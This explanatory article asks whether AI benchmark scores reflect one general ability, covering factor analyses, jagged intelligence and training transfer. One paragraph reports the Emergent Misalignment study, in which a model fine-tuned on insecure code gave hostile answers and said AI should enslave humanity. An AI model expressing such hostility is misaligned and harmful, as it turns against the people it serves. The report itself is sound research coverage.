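Maths and coding scores vary by the same amount and correlate at 0.6, so the analysis gives them equal weight, and the first component is their sum. The second is their difference. Every sum is 40 points from the average of 100, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1,600. Every difference is 20 points from the average of 0, so the variance is 400. The first component therefore accounts for 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80% of the variation, and the second for the other 20%. The sums show that C and D are much better than A and B, but not that D is better than C at maths.

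If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For the table, this is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8, or 80%. Ten benchmarks with the same correlation would give 64%. Even five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and chance would raise that figure in a small sample. Researchers therefore compare their results with random tables of the same shape and keep only the components larger than chance would produce.

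Factor analysis is similar, but it treats the variation in each benchmark's scores as partly shared with other benchmarks and partly specific to that benchmark, and it models only the shared part. A factor that accounts for 75% of the shared variation may therefore account for less of the total variation.

### One dominant dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two rankings is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

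The organisation also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models have scores on all of them, partly because a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI handles these gaps by using models scored on two benchmarks to work out which benchmark is harder. If the same models score about 80% on one test and 20% on another, then 50% on the second is much more impressive than 50% on the first. A chain of such comparisons can put models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale even if they have no test in common.

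The index uses one number to summarise a model, and this works fairly well. Its median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, although the lowest is 0.46. Some correlation is inevitable because the index is calculated from scores on those same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variation. The second is barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, which take many steps and often involve operating software, but relatively weak at vision and very hard maths. It is named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

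Academic studies have found a larger first component. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used factor analysis on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the same company's scores as of July 2026 and counted each effort level of a model as a separate model. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores mainly from developers' own reports. His five core benchmarks cover exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, contest maths, short programs and graduate-level science.

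| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About half |

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. Epoch AI's figure is probably lower than the others because its benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, including video and computer use.

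Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure something different from exam-style tests. They correlated with the exam-style tests almost as strongly as with one another, and did not form a factor of their own. Three factors predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark better than one did, but the improvement was only about 4% of the variation in scores, and one factor did better with a different kind of prediction program. The scores probably have more than one dimension, but those beyond the first add little.

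### Why Krakauer speaks of a rise and fall

Krakauer calls the first component G. The rise and fall in his title refers to G's share of the variation, which he calculated for four periods using four of his benchmarks, but newer models scored higher and higher on G itself.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
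| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the share peaked between March 2023 and March 2024 because every company was then training larger networks on more text, so models differed mainly in network size and the amount of text used. Companies then began to specialise. Some models reasoned at length before answering, others had extra training in coding, and many could use tools.

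This is plausible, but there are too few models to show it. The last figure comes from only four, and Krakauer treats it as a description, not a tested result, because in his simulations even seven models with unrelated scores give a first component that explains 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty. Some of the benchmarks were also close to their ceiling by late 2024, so the small differences left between models were partly noise, which lowers correlations. When he instead adds the models one by one to a growing pool, the share stays above 90%.

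He also reports that abilities trade off against each other beneath G, because most of the correlations that remain after he subtracts G from the scores are negative, averaging −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same result. In the table of four models, subtracting the sum leaves only the difference between maths and coding, so a model above average on one must be below average on the other. With five benchmarks of almost equal weight, as in his data, the same arithmetic gives an average of about −0.25 whatever the models' abilities.

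### Separate efforts can look like one ability

A strong first component can appear even when no single underlying ability produces all the scores. Suppose four companies each have a maths team and a vision team that share no ideas, data or code. Every year, each team raises its company's score in its subject by 20 points. The table gives each company's maths score, then its vision score.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
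|---|---|---|---|
| Strong maths team, strong vision team | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | 80, 80 |
| Strong maths team, weak vision team | 40, 20 | 60, 40 | 80, 60 |
| Weak maths team, strong vision team | 20, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 80 |
| Weak maths team, weak vision team | 20, 20 | 40, 40 | 60, 60 |

Within any one year, maths and vision scores are unrelated. Across all 12 models, they correlate at 0.73, and the first principal component accounts for 86% of the variation, but only because the newer models are better at both. If a company closed its vision team, its models' maths scores would keep rising but their vision scores would not.

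Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can remove the effect of time by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores against release dates, then keeping only each model's distance above or below it. This would reduce the correlation in the invented table to zero, but a correlation remains in real data. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the adjusted scores still correlated at 0.71 on average. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Time therefore explains part of the pattern but not most of it.

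This adjustment can remove too much or too little. If a new training method made models better at everything, the adjustment would remove that gain too, even though it is the kind of general improvement researchers are looking for. The adjustment also misses differences in budget between models released in the same month. A rich company can afford both a good maths team and a good vision team, so its models can score high in both areas for separate reasons.

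### Is the general factor just size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested whether the general factor mostly reflects model size. He used 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Removing the effect of size lowered it to 0.48, still about as high as the correlations between many tests given to people.

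Kearns also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. His preferred analysis includes model size and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near the top. It produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and he concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But when he rescaled the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor.

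Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same public leaderboard. They analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, repeatedly drawing different samples of questions. They consistently found a strong general factor, along with weaker factors specific to each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relationship was far more stable than the one between size and any specific factor.

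Both studies had fewer independent models than the totals suggest, because many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies of a small number of networks. Both also found that size matters a great deal. Whether this counts against generality depends on the question. If enlarging a network improves its arithmetic, science and detection of sarcasm, then those abilities do rise together, from a single cause. But extra training in arithmetic wouldn't necessarily improve the other two.

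### Which tests get into the analysis

An analysis of benchmark scores can reveal only the dimensions of ability that its benchmarks measure. Zhu left the one benchmark with images out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the number of models with complete scores from 96 to at most 66. The result therefore doesn't show whether models that are better with text are also better with images.

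Haznitrama and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern. They gave ten models picture puzzles from a well-known kind of intelligence test, which involve finding the missing pattern in a grid. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be sure, and the combined score on these puzzles and the researchers' other tests correlated strongly with the standard benchmarks (0.86). Still, the puzzle result suggests that the first component would shrink if researchers used a wider range of tests.

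Developers also train their models with benchmarks in mind. When Google announced Gemini 3, it listed results on nineteen of them. A company that collects training data for each benchmark can raise all the scores together, even if the training helps with nothing else. Krakauer points out that human intelligence testing has no such feedback, because nobody redesigns people to improve their scores.

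Faulty questions are less likely to explain the pattern. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites a review that judged 42% of the questions invalid in GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark in Krakauer's set, but random faults like these would normally weaken correlations. However, Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of language-model benchmarks come with no evidence that they measure what their makers say they do, so a strong factor across benchmarks is not necessarily a factor across the abilities the benchmarks are named after.

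Some training makes scores on different tests diverge. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of the instruction-following score that the general factor didn't explain. They tended to do worse on the corresponding part of the score for reasoning about long stories, though that link was much less consistent.

Epoch AI's essay describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies everything, so improving it makes a model better at every task. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. *AI in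 2025* (2025), a review of that year's progress, similarly argues that models got better at what developers had explicitly trained them for, such as coding and vision, but did not improve hugely at everything else.

Neither argument is strong. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance, and the review is an overall judgement rather than a measurement. The factor analyses show that abilities rise together across models, but they can't show how much of that rise came from developers improving each ability separately.

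### Jagged intelligence

Users often notice how uneven a model is before they notice how general it is. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell explains that the term describes systems that excel at some problems but fail surprisingly on others that look similar. In a word problem she gives as an example, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added the detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

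Those models are now old, but newer ones have gaps too. Stanford HAI gives the example of models that can win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad but can't reliably tell the time.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested models on pictures that nobody can take in at a glance. One task was to follow a tangled rope from end to end and list the labels along it. Another was to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. The exam had 17 tasks with five pictures each, and answers had to be exactly right.

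| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5, the best model | 10.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% |
| Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs | 24.7% to 50.6% |

Claude Fable 5 topped most reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time. More reasoning hardly helped any of the models. Programs helped most on tasks with a reliable method they could follow, but they often made mistakes on realistic pictures, and the models frequently didn't notice.

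The scores show that a model can be among the best in the world at one kind of difficult work and still do very badly at something people find easy. They don't measure how often models fail at ordinary visual tasks, because Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks around something they suspected models couldn't do.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models on several versions of a task in which the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time, and loses marks for needlessly reopening a box. People find it hard to remember where they have looked. The models had a full list of their previous moves, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Adding a written description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1. Some models were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of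 the easier picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

Such comparisons can be unfair to the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in these experiments may get instructions and practice rounds, while the models get neither. A limit on answer length can also cause failures. Such a limit may explain some of the low scores in the box task, where Haznitrama and colleagues restricted how much a model could reason before each move. It is a less convincing explanation for the rope and aerial photograph tasks, because overall scores stayed low at every level of reasoning effort Zhang and colleagues tried.

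### Chatbots and voting rules

A gap in a model's abilities can also affect people who aren't looking for one. In the weeks before the November 2026 US elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers given in October about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

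Someone who has watched a chatbot explain constitutional law will naturally trust it to give a registration deadline. Getting the deadline wrong is a different kind of failure from losing track of a rope. Deadlines change, and a model that doesn't look them up will rely on old text, however well it reasons.

In a nonprofit's test of chatbots on voting questions, NPR reports, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all the chatbots had done badly on the same questions, the question would have mattered more. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface meant for programmers, though the nonprofit says it got similar results through the ordinary website. Claude ranked high on reasoning and coding leaderboards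 but, whatever the reason, was not among the more reliable chatbots on voting.

### How both can be true

Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. That seems to contradict the factor analyses, in which benchmarks predict each other better among models than tests do among people. The two claims are about different comparisons. A correlation compares models with one another, while jaggedness compares one model's results on different tasks. Another invented table shows how far apart these can be:

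| | Olympiad maths | Reading a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Typical adult | 2 | 98 |

The three models' scores correlate perfectly, so one component accounts for all the variation. A model that is better at maths is also better at reading a clock. Yet even the best model is far worse than an ordinary adult at reading a clock, which adults find easy.

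The analysis starts by subtracting each benchmark's average score, so it can't detect when every model does badly on the same benchmark. Hardy and colleagues found that differences between benchmarks, which this step removes, accounted for 43% of the variation in the leaderboard's scores, more than any other single source they examined. Not all of those differences are jaggedness, because some tests are hard for people too. Researchers also need human scores to distinguish jaggedness from general difficulty.

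Tasks that every model fails don't appear in the analysis, because scores that are all zero can't correlate with anything. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks with pictures, and a benchmark made only of tasks like these would be of little use for a factor analysis.

A single benchmark score can also hide gaps. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, where a small change in a question's wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. Two models that both score 90% may fail on different questions, and a user can't tell from the scores which ones.

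The general factor therefore supports predictions about which of two models will do better much more than it supports predictions about which tasks a single model can do. A model that has beaten another on several benchmarks will probably beat it on the next one too, at least if the next one is of a familiar kind. But we can't safely conclude that a model can read a clock because it solved an olympiad problem, even though nearly every person who could solve the problem could also read a clock.

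### Has the unevenness shrunk?

Some gaps have closed. In the experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues, the best models matched or beat people on the text versions of all three tests, and most of the remaining difference was in the versions with pictures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest of the ten models, also tended to do worse in the conditions that people found difficult. The other eight either showed no such tendency or did relatively better in those conditions.

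Chatbots' answers about elections have probably improved as well. In early 2024, a panel of election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of five models' answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). The 2026 test used different questions and scoring, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the answers improved.

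But a model can improve at everything without its abilities becoming more even. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were far better at maths than the models of 2023, yet they got only 3.5% and 10.6% of the picture tasks right. Unless older models were better at the picture tasks, the gap between the two abilities has grown. Companies have released stronger models since the July 2026 test, and some may do better.

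Lists of failures are a poor measure of the trend, because researchers look for new failures as soon as models overcome the old ones. A fair measurement would give people and several generations of models the same broad set of tasks, chosen without regard to how hard they are for models. None of these studies did that. The evidence suggests that the best models of 2026 are less uneven than earlier ones on text-only tasks, but in the middle of the year they were still extremely uneven on tasks that require careful looking.

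## Does training a model on one task make it better at others?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This may be because training on one task improves the others, or because developers worked on each ability separately. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers train a copy of a model on one kind of task, then test both the original and the copy on other kinds. Several groups have done this with open models since 2025. Training on maths often raises scores in other subjects, though part of the rise has little to do with learning. The training also usually makes the model worse at something.

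### Coverage and transfer

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word, covers many tasks at once. A network gets better at translating when it has to predict a French translation from the English above it, and better at arithmetic when it has to predict the last line of a sum. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pre-training works so well because there is so much text and nobody has to decide which tasks to include (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, 2025).

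A model can do many tasks for two reasons. One is coverage, which means the training text contained examples of each task and the model learned each task from its own examples. The other is transfer, which means learning one task made the model better at another. A chatbot that can summarise a contract and convert a recipe to metric units may have seen thousands of examples of both, so its range alone isn't evidence of transfer. The difference matters most for tasks that people have written little about, because coverage can't help there.

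Pre-training a large model again with one subject left out would be very expensive, so most experiments study the shorter training that follows pre-training. Researchers can test whether this training improves performance on tasks that are rare in text. They can also check whether the model had already seen the test questions, and whether training that teaches nothing would have raised the score as much.

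### Training on maths and testing on everything else

Researchers train models on maths problems in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, the model learns to reproduce worked answers, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks the results. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences.

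*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning and imitation by training Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, only on maths problems. Both methods raised its score on a school maths contest from 13% to more than 50%. Reinforcement learning also raised its programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, its score stayed at about 70% after reinforcement learning and fell to 42% after imitation. Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on maths generalises well and imitation often doesn't.

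A similar experiment from October 2026 was less encouraging. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the same Qwen model and used maths problems from the same collection. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives some of their scores in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Gemma before | Gemma, reinforcement |
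|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
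| Refusing when it should | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Outside maths, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on eight of the 14 tests and lowered it on six, while Gemma's score rose on four and fell on ten. On eight of the tests, one model's score rose and the other's fell, although both had trained on the same problems. However, Google had already fine-tuned this version of Gemma as an assistant, so the models were not equally prepared, and the training barely improved even Gemma's maths.

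Qwen's score on the planning benchmark before training also differed between the two studies, from 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' tests to 54.3% in the later one. After reinforcement learning, it scored about 65% in both. Maths training improved planning by 55 points or by 12, depending on how the researchers ran the original model. The untrained model probably often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program expected. Training on any subject would have fixed that if it taught the model to finish with a clear answer.

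*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. But eight of the models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. In other subjects, three models lost more than 20 points, while the remaining 15 gained an average of 1.3 points.

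Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a small model themselves, one on maths, one on programming and one on a mixture of other subjects. Maths training helped with programming but lowered scores in areas such as law, medicine and finance. They think maths and programming share a way of reasoning, in fixed logical steps, that these other areas lack. They also say the pattern holds whichever model they start with, but their figures are more mixed. A small Llama model they trained on maths improved by 6.5 points in maths and also by 1.4 points elsewhere.

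### Which scores rise after any training

A model's scores in some subjects seem to improve whichever subject it is trained on. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from maths, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

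| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved maths almost as much as training on maths did. But logic and puzzles each improved much only after training on that same subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern across six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Maths, programming and science improved after training on any of the six, while logic, predicting a program's output and reading tables each needed training on that subject to improve.

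Both groups suspect that pre-training explains why maths scores improved while puzzle scores stayed flat. The internet contains a great deal of maths and relatively few logic-grid puzzles. On this view, the model already had the mathematical ability, and almost any practice at reasoning brought it out. The improvement in maths would then come from what pre-training had covered, and the flat puzzle scores would show how little the training transferred to other tasks.

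Some of the gains may be less impressive than they seem. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10%, presumably because it often gave no readable answer. After maths training it scored 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

An experiment with random rewards gives more reason for doubt. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes how researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so the model couldn't learn from them which answers were right. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark and a related model, and their gain of about 20 points from training on other subjects is no larger than random rewards can produce.

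Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test questions were already in the model's training text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 4%. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in a newer Qwen model but none in Llama or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Another explanation is that the training algorithm exaggerates habits the model already has, such as working out a problem in the style of computer code.

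In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on puzzles alone, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They measured the share of very hard maths problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. Imitation raised that share by 7 percentage points, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 6. The puzzles seem to have taught the model something about combining steps that it could apply to the maths it had already learned in earlier training.

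The other result comes from *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small Qwen model to play 100 simple games, drawn as grids of text characters, and then tested it on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds. Its accuracy rose from 56.0% before training to 63.5% after. Copies trained on maths and programming instead scored 62.3% and 59.0%. The small lead over the maths copy may only reflect more varied practice, because a game can produce endless different episodes, while the maths copy practised on just 100 problems. The rise of more than seven points after training on games is a better sign of transfer. However, the effects of the games on contest maths and real software repairs were inconclusive.

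### New ability or better use of an old one

If a model solves more problems after training, it may have gained an ability or just become more reliable. Researchers can check by giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave each model 1,024. On MATH-500, maths training raised the share of problems Qwen solved at the first attempt from 73% to 87%, while the share it solved within 1,024 attempts went from 98% to 97%. Training had mostly made Qwen more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

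The result was different on BoxNet, a planning puzzle. Before maths training, the model solved 3.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. Maths training raised these to 9.9% and 51%, although it included nothing like BoxNet. This suggests that transfer can extend what a model can do, at least where the model started out very weak. Success within 1,024 attempts is an imperfect test of ability, since some successes will be luck.

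Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both kinds of result with a model of how reinforcement learning changes a preference for strategies. In simplified form, with one training problem:

new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (share on the training problem after ÷ share before)^c

Here c measures how similar the new problem looks to the training problem. Suppose training raises the use of algebra on the training problem from 20% to 80%, and lowers trial and error from 80% to 20%. Suppose also that before training, the model chose each method half the time on a new problem with c = 0.5. After training, algebra has a weight of 0.5 × √4 = 1 on the new problem, and trial and error has a weight of 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25, so the model chooses algebra 1/1.25 = 80% of the time.

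Suppose training raises a model's chance of choosing algebra over trial and error from 50% to 80%, and this preference carries over to a new problem. The model is then more likely to choose a method that works if only algebra works, but its chance falls from 50% to 20% if only trial and error does. How far the preference spreads depends on how similar the problems are, but even on a similar problem it may not help.

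The theory simplifies a great deal, but some of its predictions fit what the models did. For each of 240 questions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About one in eight of the answers after training used a method not found in the untrained model's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

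### Forgetting

A network uses the same weights for all its abilities, so changing them for one task can damage others. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Training by imitation seems especially likely to cause it. After Qwen and Gemma learned to reproduce worked maths answers, their scores on one set of science questions fell to zero, from 42% and 37% respectively. A model that scores zero may still retain some science knowledge but no longer answer in the required way, though the user gets no answer in either case.

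The order of training matters too, and so can its difficulty. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38% on science after training on science alone, but its score fell to 25% when they then trained it on maths. Training on maths first and science second gave a science score of 41%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on difficult maths gave better contest scores than training on a mixture, but left the model 9 points worse at simple programming problems.

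Training on several tasks at once reduces the problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on maths, science and logic at the same time scored 95% on logic, compared with 88% when trained on logic alone. When the model trained on the three subjects one after another, the worst order left it at 64% on logic, even though logic came last. But mixed training gave slightly lower scores in maths.

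Dispositions can spread much further than skills. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned a general readiness to do harm, which can affect its answers on any subject, whereas getting better at programming doesn't give a model medical knowledge it lacks.

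### Teaching people and models the same facts

Most comparisons between people and models are unfair because the two have learned from very different material. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), avoided this problem by teaching both the same invented facts, a ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by imaginary skill at chess. Learners judged true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, then found out whether they were right. The two names in each pair always appeared in the same order.

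The test included pairs in reverse order and pairs that were not adjacent in the ranking. Someone who has learned that Lincoln beats Einstein and Einstein beats Presley should be able to work out that Presley doesn't beat Lincoln. People got 90% of the answers right when the ranking placed Einstein above Presley, and 86% when it placed Presley above Einstein. Three fine-tuned models with about 70 billion parameters averaged 79% and 73%. The models recalled every original statement but scored no better than chance when the names were reversed.

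People also learned faster. They needed about ten rounds to get 90% of the original statements right, while the fine-tuned models needed 35. Most people said they had built the whole ranking in their heads, and those people made very few mistakes. The models didn't build a ranking by themselves, although they could use one if the researchers supplied it.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because Han and McClelland left out 18 of their 72 participants for not learning the original statements well enough. The models are also old. The result also depends on how a model receives the facts. When the researchers put the statements in the prompt instead of changing the weights, the models passed 90% within two rounds, faster than people. They also generalised better than they had after fine-tuning, though still not as well as people. Facts in a prompt last only as long as the conversation,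 unless someone supplies them again.

### Sutskever's claim

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this fundamental. He was puzzled that they could do well on hard tests but make basic mistakes at work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

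Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

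The comparison between the two students is of limited help. When Patel asked what had prepared the second student, Sutskever answered that some people just have "it". In that case, the student's success after 100 hours reflects broad ability they already had, and doesn't show that 100 hours of practice taught them more about other work than 10,000 hours would have. Psychologists have found very little transfer between distant skills in people, so models are not clearly worse at it. Puzzles may have improved OLMo's maths, whereas no one has reliably shown that chess does the same for schoolchildren.

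Patel also suggested that pre-training might be the model's equivalent of the 10,000 hours of practice, since the text already contains that practice. Sutskever answered that people learn from a tiny fraction of that data and know far less, but know it more deeply. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He said evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can hardly have prepared them for maths or programming, which they also learn quickly.

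Sutskever's claim is strongest about how much practice a learner needs and how well it copes with small changes to a familiar task. Han and McClelland's experiment supports him on both points for fine-tuning. His claim is weaker as a prediction of what models will be able to do. Within a year of his interview on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), AI had solved hundreds of open maths problems and a cipher that people had failed to solve for two centuries. These results don't refute Sutskever, since a poor learner can still become extremely capable with enough practice, but they show that the poor learning he describes puts no obvious limit on what models can achieve.

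### Why laboratories build so many training tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in an environment, which consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a rule for scoring the result. In each standard GlyphBench game, for example, the model sees a grid, chooses moves for at most 512 turns, and receives a total score between −1 and 1. An environment for office work might contain a copy of a spreadsheet program and a check on the finished accounts.

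Reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, requires someone to choose which tasks to include. Sutskever said he had heard that all the AI companies have teams that only produce new reinforcement learning environments. Laboratories also buy environments from outside firms.

The experiments suggest why companies don't train on maths and wait for other skills to improve. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six of their subjects, including logic-grid puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. It scored 39% on new puzzles of this kind. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from the same starting point with a focus on maths, scored 1%, although it did slightly better on ordinary maths problems. A company whose customers want a particular task done is much safer building a training environment for that task than hoping that training on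 other tasks will improve it.

Sutskever suspects that competition also leads developers to take ideas for training environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on at launch, often without meaning to. If the resulting skills don't carry over to other tasks, benchmark scores will rise faster than usefulness. He offered this as a possible explanation for the gap he had noticed between the two, but had no measurements to support it.

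### Piece by piece, or one general skill

The large number of environments fits what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately. But practice on enough different tasks may also produce a general skill that works on new ones. Patel suggested to Sutskever that developers could either keep adding environments or look for a way of training that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at another.

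Training a model in more environments should raise its scores on tasks that nobody trained it for if the practice builds a general skill. If developers are only assembling separate abilities, each new environment should improve performance on its own task and do little for the others.

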